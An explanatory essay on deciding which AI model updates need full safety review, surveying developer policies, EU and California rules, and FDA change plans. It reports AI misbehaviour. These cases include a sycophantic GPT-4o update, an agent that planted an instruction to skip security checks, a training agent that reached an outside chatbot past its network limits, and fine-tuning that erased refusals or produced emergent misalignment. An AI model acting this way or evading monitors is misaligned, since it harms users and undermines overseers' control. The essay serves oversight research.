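# Letting AI models decide which model updates need a full safety review

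## What is triage of model updates, and why automate it?

Triage of model updates means sorting changes to a deployed AI system by how risky they look. Changes that look risky get a full review, the complete safety assessment that a developer gives a major new model. Changes that look harmless get a light review, a short and mostly automated set of checks. Emergency departments triage patients when they cannot treat everyone at once, and AI developers have a similar shortage because they change their models far more often than they can repeat a full review. A triage model is an automated system that does this sorting. It might be a simple statistical predictor or a language model similar to the one whose updates it sorts.

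Model updates need sorting because of how developers build and test models. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes four usual steps for a language model: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The developer then freezes the weights, so evaluators test the same model that the public will use, and their findings hold until the next update. After that, strictly speaking, the findings describe a model that is no longer in service, and someone has to decide how much of the testing to repeat.

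### Kinds of update

A model update is any change to a deployed AI system that can alter its behaviour. Many such changes leave the weights alone.

- New pretraining builds a model from scratch on a very large body of text and other data. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was new in this sense.
- Further post-training adjusts the weights of an existing model, for example with ratings of its answers. OpenAI withdrew one such update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it had made the model sycophantic. The Future Society, in *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, recalls a user who wrote of having stopped their medication and begun a spiritual awakening. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them.
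- An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains on top of a frozen model. *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* (2026) sets out a plan for a security tool in which engineers try a new prompt first, then an adapter of the common type called LoRA, and edit the main weights only if both fall short.
- Compression makes a model cheaper to run. The usual method, quantization, stores each weight in fewer bits. A model with 14 billion weights takes up about 28 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 7 at 4 bits, and the rounding can change its answers.
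- A system prompt is the standing text of instructions that a developer places before every conversation. When tests of Claude Mythos 5 turned up weaknesses in some areas of child safety, Anthropic dealt with most of them by changing the system prompt of its claude.ai website, and left the retraining for later models.
- New tools and memories change what a model can reach and what it carries from one task to the next. Mistral's addition of web search to its Le Chat assistant is an ordinary case. A less ordinary one appears in a survey by Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*: after practice on tampered tasks, an agent that rewrites other agents added a standing instruction to skip the security check on encrypted web connections. Later versions inherited the instruction and produced insecure code on ordinary tasks.
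- Safety classifiers are separate models that screen requests and answers. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, except that Fable runs with classifiers on top, as the LessWrong post *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* explains.
- Serving software loads the model and runs it. In the security-tool project, an automatic migration of model files swapped the weights in the middle of an experiment, without any action by an operator.

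That last case is a problem for any triage scheme because nobody had proposed a change, so there was nothing to sort. Triage covers only updates that a person or program has recorded.

### Full review and light review

The public record of a full review is the system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model. One Anthropic system card covers child safety, suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, political bias, election integrity, malicious use of agents, and prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material an agent reads). It also includes red-teaming, in which outside specialists attack the model to find its weak points, and an alignment assessment, which looks for conduct the developer did not intend. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also draws on sources beyond the model itself, such as outside research, expert consultation, monitoring after release, and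 investigations of serious incidents.

The review ends with a written judgement of risk. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. These documents are long. The card for the previous generation ran to 319 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, another LessWrong post.

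The time all this takes is harder to establish because the public figures mostly cover outside testers and leave out the developer's own staff. miclchen collected those figures in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, with help from an AI model and some spot checks. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, worked on GPT-5 for three weeks. The UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, and Apollo Research, another outside tester, declined to give a formal assessment of that model because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. A full review therefore takes weeks if the testers get the time they ask for.

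A light review can be little more than a comparison of two versions. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends running each update on a fixed regression set, which stays the same from version to version, and on a fresh set of different cases. It then computes the share of requests on which the type of outcome changed:

D = Pr[ g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x) ]

Here x is a request, and g is the outcome that a version of the system chooses for it: answer, abstain, pass to a human, or authorise an action. If the old version refused 300 of 1,000 test requests and the new one answers 20 of those while treating everything else as before, D is 0.02, and a reviewer has 20 cases to read. *RADE* acknowledges that D does not count a change from a correct answer to a dangerous one, because the outcome is still an answer, so the developer has to score the content as well. Running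 such a test set takes little human labour and some computing time, probably minutes or hours.

Evidence that is easy to gather is not always enough to judge an update, though. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, could not judge two proposed changes to an agent's safety gate from a log of 7,200 past episodes, because both changes let the agent act again after a refusal and the log contained no such situations. They were able to judge both changes by rerunning only the blocked episodes from saved states.

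The two kinds of review are also less distinct than their names suggest, because full reviews draw on earlier ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relies on the finding that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed. Fable 5 is the reference model here, meaning an earlier, fully reviewed model with which the developer compares the new one. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends the same comparative argument for systems that keep changing, supported by regression results and records of each release approval.

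### The two errors

Triage errs when it sends a harmful update to light review, which is a false clearance, or a harmless one to full review, which wastes reviewers' time. Three quantities describe how often these errors happen. The base rate is the share of all updates that are harmful. The flag rate is the share of all updates that triage sends to full review. Recall is the share of harmful updates that triage sends to full review. The table shows an invented example with 100 updates.

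| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sent to full review | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Sent to light review | 1 | 79 | 80 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The base rate is 5%, the flag rate is 20%, and recall is 80% (four of the five harmful updates). The model makes one false clearance and causes 16 needless full reviews. Neither overall accuracy nor recall is a good guide alone. A system that cleared every update would be 95% accurate with a recall of zero, and one that flagged every update would have a recall of 100%. Recall has to be compared with the flag rate, because picking updates at random gives, on average, a recall equal to the flag rate. A triage model therefore shows skill only to the extent that its recall exceeds its flag rate.

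Two experiments give an idea of real values, though both used automated gates, which are stricter than triage because they approve or reject updates. In *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026), an AI analyst for drug-equivalence studies proposed 191 updates to itself. An independent evaluation placed 47 of them over the permitted limit of 0.05, and the gate stopped all 47, along with 14 acceptable ones. In triage terms, that is a base rate of 25%, a flag rate of 32% and a recall of 100%, an excellent result on a narrow task where the researchers could measure harm as a single number. In *Safe Personal RSI* (2026), a gate for updates to personal assistants rejected 20 of 21 attempts, but a gate can reject nearly everything without being able to tell safe updates from unsafe ones. For one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, seven of the eight rejections were for lost usefulness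 and only one was for risk, which provides, in the study's words, "little evidence of safety separation".

A needless full review takes a known amount of staff time and causes a known delay, while the harm from a false clearance has no clear upper limit and falls largely on users. Suppose that a full review costs R more than a light one and would prevent a harm worth H if the update is harmful, and that the update is harmful with probability p. Full review is then worthwhile when pH > R, or p > R/H. If H is fifty times R, the developer should send any update with more than a 2% chance of being harmful to full review, even though the great majority of those reviews will find nothing.

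Needless full reviews are also easier to notice than false clearances. A needless review produces a long report showing no problem, and managers will notice the expense. A false clearance goes unnoticed until something goes wrong, and perhaps even after that. A developer who adjusts triage based on visible mistakes will therefore tend to send fewer updates to full review. But a needless review can also cause harm when it delays a safety fix.

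### Degrees of automation

The simplest kind of automated triage is a set of fixed rules. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, has a table that shows whether each type of change leaves each piece of existing safety evidence unaffected, due for review, due for a retest, or invalid. In its worked example, which uses made-up records, a major model change invalidates one piece of evidence and a prompt patch invalidates none. Rules like these are easy to inspect, but their quality depends on how well the categories are chosen. A rule that treated system prompt changes as harmless would have been a bad one for claude.ai, where the system prompt provided part of the child-safety protection.

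Rules by category can also flag too much. The Future Society went through 143 updates from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, and found that 61.1% could raise systemic risk through new features, greater capabilities or wider deployment. It wants comprehensive assessments for updates of roughly those sorts. A rule drawn that way would have a flag rate of around 60%, which would not spare the reviewers much. (The 61.1% is no estimate of the base rate, since it counts updates that could raise risk, whether or not they did.)

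A statistical risk score makes finer distinctions. A developer trains a predictor on past updates whose effects are known, using features such as the amount of new training data or the drift measured on a regression set. The predictor returns a probability for each new update, and the developer picks a threshold, for which the ratio R/H above is a starting point. This method needs a history of updates with trustworthy outcomes, including outcomes for updates that nobody examined closely.

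At the third degree of automation, a language model reads the change record (the code that changed, a description of the training data, the test results, the engineer's note) and gives a verdict with reasons. It can handle kinds of changes that no rule covers. It can also make mistakes that are hard to foresee, and much of what it reads comes from the people who want the update released.

Whatever its design, a triage system could advise a human who signs off on each decision, or it could decide alone. In the security-tool project, the improvement loop runs by itself up to a gate, and no model reaches users without human approval. A developer could also let a triage model add updates to the full-review pile but never remove one. The model then couldn't wrongly clear an update, but the developer would give up most of the savings. If a human reviewer habitually approves whatever the system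 recommends, the system is in effect making the decisions even though its role is only to advise.

### The case for automating

Much of the case for automating triage is that developers make more updates than they can fully review. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November 2026, was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). If each model needed a review of 20 working days, a developer running two reviews at a time would need 40 working days to finish all four, but seven weeks contain only 35. That leaves no time for smaller updates. The leading providers released a handful of new models in 2024 and made hundreds of updates to them, and by The Future Society's account most of those updates escaped comprehensive assessment. If that is right, automated triage would often cover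 updates that would otherwise get no review at all.

Reviewers are short of time and access. Testers told Axios, for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), that they sometimes get days with a model instead of the weeks they used to get, and that they often share one rate-limited connection with other testing groups. If a developer requires a full review of every update without adding staff, every review will end up cursory. Much of the work would also be repetition. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that an update calls into question only the evidence whose assumptions it changes, and that the amount of retesting should depend on the stakes and on how opaque the change is. At the base rate in the table above, if every update got a full review, 95 of every 100 reviews would be of harmless updates.

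Human sorting is also inconsistent. Two engineers can disagree about the same change record, and one engineer may judge it differently the day before a launch. Fixed rules and statistical scores return the same result for the same input. A language model may not, but a developer can run it a hundred times on old cases and measure how much it varies. This argument for automation is plausible, but it rests more on general experience with human judgement than on measurements of people who sort model updates.

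All of this supports sorting updates more clearly than it supports automating the work. The Future Society's 143 updates came from five companies over 16 months, which is fewer than two per company per month. A small committee could sort those in an afternoon. Published changelogs surely miss many internal changes, but the argument for a triage model is compelling only where AI agents propose the updates themselves. In one run of the drug-equivalence experiment, eight validations took 25 seconds of computing, which is faster than any committee can read change records.

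There are three main objections to automating triage. A model that judges updates to itself or to its successors may approve its own faults. The triage model and the later checks may miss the same cases, so that two layers protect little better than one. And developers, or the models themselves, may learn what makes an update look safe.

### Who has proposed it

There are few explicit proposals to automate this decision for AI models. The clearest is *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, by the independent researcher Lonkar (2026). It describes a deployment controller that assigns each change to a risk tier before anyone evaluates it. Rewording a prompt would be low-impact, altering how the agent routes its tasks would be medium-impact, and changing its access to sensitive data would be high-impact. The tier then determines how small the trial release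 must be, how long it lasts and who has to approve it. A human would not have to approve each low-impact update.

The proposal requires every update, whatever its tier, to pass a statistical test on fresh data, so a triage model cannot clear an update alone. Lonkar writes that learned classifiers "may assist triage" but should not be the only thing enforcing a requirement whose violation would be unacceptable. Lonkar also warns that an agent that proposes, evaluates and endorses its own changes can create a self-confirming loop. The supporting evidence is a simulation of the statistics, with no test on a working agent.

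Others have proposed parts of the idea. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a continually learning model may drift from its evaluated state, and automatically re-evaluating it if it exceeds that limit. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals with robots, calls for analyzing the impact of every safety-relevant change, then running targeted tests for minor changes and possibly re-evaluating the whole system for major ones. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, covers ways to identify which training runs warrant more extensive evaluation. The Future Society wants full assessment for some classes of update and simplified or no assessment for others, but does not propose automating the choice. No AI developer appears to have published a system in which a model alone decides which of the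 developer's own updates get a full review. The closest industry example is Meta, which has automated part of its risk review of product changes.

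## How is it decided today which updates get a full review?

People currently make this decision, mostly under rules that developers wrote for themselves. The wording differs, but under most of these rules a new version gets a full review if it is clearly more capable than one the developer has already assessed. Otherwise, it gets a lighter check or a place in the next periodic report, or the rules don't specify a step.

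Most of these rules also cover only catastrophes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses severe harm, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage. The sycophantic GPT-4o update of 2025 would probably not have reached that threshold, even though OpenAI had to withdraw it.

### Developers' own triggers

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers every model then in public use. Between reports, it must produce an extra analysis in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose main catastrophic risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it determines that a model used only by its staff could pose risks from misalignment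 or automated research well beyond those it has already analysed. In the second case, it must publish the analysis within 30 days.

The policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly". It also governs what Anthropic must publish rather than what it must test, and the company may well test updates that never trigger an extra analysis. Reports can be six months apart, and a report's cut-off date can fall 30 days before publication, so an update released just after one cut-off could be in use for about seven months before a report covers it.

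Earlier versions of the policy did use numerical thresholds. From October 2024, Anthropic had to carry out a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after six months of accumulated post-training improvements, and the policy's changelog records no change to those figures in 2025. Effective compute reflects both the amount of computation and the quality of the algorithms, so a method that halves the computation needed for a given result doubles the effective compute of a training run of fixed size.

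The six-month limit was a relaxation of an earlier three-month one. Anthropic (2026) records on its policy updates page that one round of evaluations finished three days late under the old limit, and that the company chose a longer interval to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. The February 2026 rewrite dropped the numbers. This removed a useful feature, because the six-month limit meant that a series of small updates would get a review even when no single one mattered much. The regular Risk Reports now partly serve that purpose.

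OpenAI has more triggers, and more of them are optional. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 May, explains how the company meets California and EU law. For models under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI promises a new risk assessment and an updated report if it has reason to believe that its grounds for accepting the model's risks have been "materially undermined". Its examples are post-training that materially changes what the model can do, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and serious incidents.

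Under the framework, OpenAI also "may from time to time" run "light touch evaluations" when it releases an updated model or suspects that a model's risks have changed. The results help it decide whether the model needs more safeguards or a new report. This is effectively triage, though the framework's wording doesn't require OpenAI to run these evaluations.

Every six months OpenAI also decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update, if a more capable model is due in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the EU's code of practice. The second exemption is generous at the current pace of releases. A company that released a stronger model every three weeks could claim it at every six-monthly decision, although each new model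 would need its own report.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an older document, remains the basis of the company's approach to severe risks. It covers new frontier models, significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, and incremental updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability. OpenAI can identify updates of this last kind only after testing them.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of 18 November 2026, instead bases the review on where a model will be used. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before they move from research to use by employees, and another before release to the public. Before employees get the model, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. A Japanese report on the post, 日本時事新聞's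 *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that some of these tests replay records of work done with Codex, the company's coding assistant. Public release requires further safety tests, automated attacks on frontier models, a review of past alerts from employee use and, for the most capable models, outside testing.

A stage-based rule can be applied without first estimating a capability gain, but it suits retrained models better than other updates. A new system prompt or tool never passes through a research stage, so it is less clear which review would cover it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, would go further by requiring structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training used in much post-training. OpenAI presents this as an early guideline and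 says it is still building towards full safety cases.

The September 2025 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls for a risk assessment when Google first deploys a new frontier model externally. Later versions of that model get a further assessment if automated benchmarks show "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Google revised the framework in April 2026, and a commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the new text as clearer about when and how the company reassesses new versions.

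### What the law adds

Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed. Signatories run lighter evaluations, which can be fully automated, at trigger points that they define in advance by time, training compute, stage of development or user access. They carry out a full risk assessment before a model first goes on the market, and again if something materially undermines their justification for accepting its risks. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, they must finish the assessment before releasing the change.

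The code also has a category for models that need less scrutiny. Under its Appendix 2.2, a developer may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if it meets all of these conditions:

- After identifying the risks afresh, the developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the harm could come about.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on every relevant lightweight benchmark. The benchmarks must be at least state of the art, and the developer may disregard small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
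- The developer knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances or safety mitigations that could foreseeably increase the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has grown. (Propensities are what a model tends to do, and affordances are the tools and access it has.)

The developer applies these conditions to each risk separately, so a model might meet them for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks. A model that meets them for a given risk is exempt from independent outside evaluation for that risk, and one that meets them for every risk is also exempt from the six-monthly report. The reasoning is familiar in the industry. For example, the Frontier Model Forum describes "relative capability assessments", in which a developer might check that a new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than one it has already judged safe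 enough to release.

Under the code, a model can serve as the reference only if the developer knows it well and has no reason to doubt that its risks are acceptable. The model must also have gone through the full process, unless it was on the market before the code appeared in July 2025. This second requirement prevents a developer from approving ten small updates in a row by comparing each with the one before.

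The code waives the six-monthly report if a model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed. OpenAI's framework summarizes this rule more loosely, waiving the report if the model's *capabilities* have not *materially* changed. An update that made a model more deceptive but no more skilled would require a report under the code but might not under OpenAI's version, although the separate duty to reassess a model whose justification no longer holds might still apply.

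Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider, with a provider's duties, if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. This threshold does not apply to the original developer's own updates, which are all part of the life of one model, however much computing power they take.

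California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The act does not define that phrase, but it requires large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they determine that a modification is substantial. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it uses for this purpose, sets no separate test for substantial modification. Anthropic addresses the law in a separate compliance document.

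Medical regulators have gone furthest in deciding beforehand which updates need a full review. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally expects medical device makers to file a new submission before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, makers have been able to include a predetermined change control plan in their original submission. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the maker will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, changes that follow it need no new submission.

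For example, the maker of a program that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new types of scanner, test each new version on cases kept out of training, and release a version only if it still finds at least 95% of the collapsed lungs. The plan would not cover a version that also looks for tumours, because that would be a new use. The FDA's guidance allows for both automatic and manual updates, so an automated test can be the last step before release. People exercise their judgement earlier, when they write and authorise the plan.

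Such a plan is harder to write for a general-purpose model. The X-ray program does one task, and its maker can measure its error rate, but nobody can list everything people will do with a chatbot. A developer could still write a plan for narrow kinds of update, such as compressing a model or retraining a safety classifier on new examples of attacks.

### One update under every rule

An invented example shows how much the rules differ. A developer has a fully reviewed model, trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Two months after release, the developer adds a round of reinforcement learning on programming tasks, using another 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or 10% of the original training. The model's score rises from 70% to 74% on a programming benchmark and from 60% to 63% on a short cybersecurity test. Its biology scores stay the same. The new version also refuses fewer borderline requests, as the developer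 intended.

| Rule | What decides the matter | Probable result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Whether the model is significantly more capable than those already analysed | No extra analysis; the next Risk Report covers it |
| Anthropic, 2024 and 2025 versions | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of post-training | No comprehensive assessment yet |
| OpenAI | Whether the grounds for accepting the risks still hold | A light-touch evaluation if OpenAI chooses to run one, and stage reviews before employee use and release |
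| Google | New capabilities or a material increase in performance | Could go either way |
| EU code of practice | Whether the earlier justification still holds | Probably not "similarly safe" for cyberattacks; full assessment only if the change is material |
| EU one-third guideline | Computing power that another company spends on a modification | Does not apply to the developer; another company doing the same work would stay below the threshold |
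| California | The developer's own test of substantial modification | Unknown without that test |
| FDA, if the model is part of a medical device | Whether an authorised plan describes the change | Outside any likely plan, so the ordinary rule applies |

No rule in the table clearly requires a full review. The EU code comes closest, partly because the updated model refuses less. A developer that made this change deliberately knows of a difference in propensities that could increase risk, so the model can't qualify as "similarly safe", whatever its benchmark results. The same change matters little under the Anthropic and Google triggers, because refusing less is not a capability.

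The answer in this example also depends heavily on who applies the rule. Two careful reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether a four-point gain on a programming benchmark is "material". If the developer made four such updates, two months apart, Anthropic's old six-month rule would have required an assessment. Under the current policy, a reviewer has to notice that the small gains have added up, or wait for the next Risk Report.

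### Capability triggers need a capability test

A rule that requires a full review only after a capability gain is hard to apply, because measuring the gain is a large part of the review. Developers therefore use a quick test to decide whether to run the more demanding ones. This is reasonable if the quick test reliably detects gains in dangerous abilities, but there are several reasons to doubt that it does.

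One is statistical. Suppose that the cybersecurity test in the example has n questions, and that the old and new versions answer shares p₁ and p₂ of them correctly. If each version gets its own random sample of questions, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ]

With 200 questions per version and scores of 60% and 63%, the standard error of the difference is about 4.9 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is about plus or minus 9.5 points. The developer therefore cannot tell a three-point gain from no gain. Cutting the margin to three points would take about 2,000 questions per version, though giving both versions the same questions and comparing their answers one by one would reduce that number.

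If a rule lets an update through whenever the new score is no higher "within the margin of error", an imprecise test makes it easier to pass. The EU code tries to prevent this by requiring that the margin of error be negligible and that the safety margin be wide enough to allow for measurement error. The developers' own triggers have no comparable requirement.

Testers may also miss an ability that appears only with good prompting, the right tools or many attempts. When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy, it found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques of this kind, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, though it considered the risk of a serious underestimate low. OpenAI treats any one-time measurement of a frontier model's abilities as a lower bound, because better techniques may later bring out more. A lower bound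 can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe, so this prudent approach fits poorly with using a single light evaluation to clear an update.

Developers have partly answered this by acting before they are certain. OpenAI treats a model as having crossed a capability threshold when it cannot rule that out, and it did so in August 2026 with a forthcoming model, Astra. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes "preliminary evidence" that Astra might have reached the company's highest level of cyber risk. After determining on 7 August that this was possible, OpenAI required monitoring whenever Astra used tools and held Astra work to its strictest security requirements. A significant number of jobs stayed paused until they could meet those requirements.

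Anthropic similarly promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, after finding that ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was becoming harder and more subjective. Judging whether a model is clearly more capable than a named one is easier than judging whether it has crossed a dangerous threshold. This approach requires more reviews. It works well for large jumps in capability, but for a mid-sized update the easier question has no clear answer either.

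Even a perfect capability test would miss harm that doesn't come from greater capability. The GPT-4o update caused harm without making the model notably more capable, and small updates can do damage in other ways that wouldn't show up in a capability score. Of the rules above, the EU code handles this best because it also covers propensities and safeguards. But that condition applies to differences the developer knows about, and a developer who has run only a light check may not know of many.

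### Compute triggers miss better methods

One advantage of using computing power as a trigger for a full review is that a developer knows roughly how much a training run will use before it starts. Another is that the figure does not depend on how hard anyone tried to bring out the model's abilities. The weakness is that the relation between the computing power used to train a model and what the model can do keeps changing.

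Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have driven most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic has a stake in which measure regulators choose, but outside evidence supports Kaplan's claim. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a developer would increase its effective compute fourfold in a little over nine months without buying more chips.

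California's act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in the developer's later fine-tuning and other material modifications. If Kaplan's figures count operations the same way, most of the Claude models of 2026 fall outside the definition, and substantially modifying one of them would not require a report under the act.

The one-third guideline has a similar gap. A company could change another developer's model a great deal with a small amount of well-chosen training data and stay far below the threshold. Giving a model a new system prompt, a new tool or more time to think uses no training compute. In the invented example, the 10% figure is almost no help in judging whether the update is risky.

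Effective compute was meant to solve this problem by counting improvements in method. But to place a finished model on that scale, a developer has to compare its performance with that of earlier training runs, so it still needs a capability test. Raw compute is therefore more useful for requiring reviews than for waiving them. A very large training run deserves a full review whatever the first benchmarks show, but a small run may still produce a harmful model.

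### What machines do and what people decide

Much of the evidence for these decisions already comes from automated tests. Google and the EU code rely on scores from automated benchmarks, and OpenAI uses automated attacks to test a frontier model's defences before release.

The closest example of automated triage in these documents sorts model behaviour rather than model updates. In the system that OpenAI described in August, small detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the full sequence of actions. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI said the system uses roughly 20%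 as much computing as the activity it monitors.

On 20 September, an agent in training got a question out to an external chatbot through a badly configured network service, according to 日本時事新聞. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI now halts work automatically when it detects that a research model has reached the internet. The power to stop work is much easier to hand to a machine than the power to clear it.

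Anthropic plans something closer to sorting updates. Its policy sets a goal of collecting logs of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for problems, including training data or processes that conflict with the published principles the company trains Claude to follow. A model could then flag a worrying update while engineers were still making it, but the plan does not give the model authority to excuse an update from review.

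People hold that authority at both companies. At Anthropic, internal experts draft the Risk Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The officer also decides how to interpret the policy, presumably including what counts as "significantly more capable". The board and a separate oversight trust hear of the decision afterwards, and must approve it if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that competitors already pose.

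At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process. The group may also check decisions to move a model from one stage to the next, 日本時事新聞 reports.

These arrangements are fairly clear about who decides once an update has reached the top of the company, but much less clear about who decides whether to send it there. Someone has to judge whether a new adapter or a revised system prompt is a material change, and that person is often on the team that wants to release it. None of the three developers' frameworks assigns this first decision to a named official or describes a procedure for it. A triage model would most naturally take over this decision, but because the current method is largely undocumented, there is no published error rate to compare with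 the model's.

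## Do small updates have small effects on safety?

Most small updates probably do little harm, but an update's size is a poor guide to whether it will be harmful. Before testing, a developer can measure size by the number of training examples, the computing power used, the share of weights changed or the lines of code edited. The effect on the system's behaviour can be far out of proportion to these measures. One reason is that a model's skills and its safety training are stored in the same weights. As the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes, nothing keeps the two separate, so training meant to improve one can damage the other.

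### Safety lost through harmless data

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues tested whether ordinary fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller data set) weakens a model's refusals. They trained two chat models for one pass on public sets of everyday requests and helpful answers. Before and after this training, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories that the developers' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5 (most harmful). The table shows the share of answers graded 5.

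| Model | Training data | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (images) | 0% | 18.8% |

The amount of training did not explain the damage. Higher learning rates, which move the weights further at each step, generally made it worse, but extra passes over the data did not reliably do so. In a separate experiment, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten openly harmful examples cost less than 20 cents and raised its harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. A triage rule based on the number of training examples would have ranked that update as the safest.

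Adding safety examples to the Alpaca data helped only partly. The rate after training was 31.8% without them, 21.8% with 250 and 22.1% with 1,000, which is still four times the rate before training. These models date from 2023, so the size of the effect may be different in current ones.

### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found a stranger effect, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on only insecure code, and the model began to misbehave on questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that it told users to electrocute themselves and argued for eradicating humanity. How often it misbehaved depended on the questions. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), the rate was 20% on eight questions that Betley's team picked for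 their interesting results, and 6% on 48 questions that the team had registered in advance.

One explanation is that the original model already contains something like a malicious character, and that narrow training strengthens it. The title of *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) summarises this view. If it is right, the update has little to build, and a very small one could be enough. Experiments with adapters support this. A LoRA adapter adds a correction to a frozen matrix of weights W₀:

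W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B and A are two thin matrices, α sets the strength of the correction, and the rank r is the matrices' shared inner dimension. A rank-1 adapter can change each weight matrix it modifies along only one direction. Domingues and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single rank-1 adapter produced emergent misalignment.

Later work has reproduced the effect, but not consistently. Schreiber and Goldstein found it in GPT-4o, then tested 12 open models by training each on secure and on insecure code and comparing the results. Only two of the 12 became misaligned in both of their training runs, and both had more than 200 billion weights. Three more became misaligned in one run but not the other, although the two runs differed only in their random seed, so a reviewer could not have told those runs apart by any measure of the update's size.

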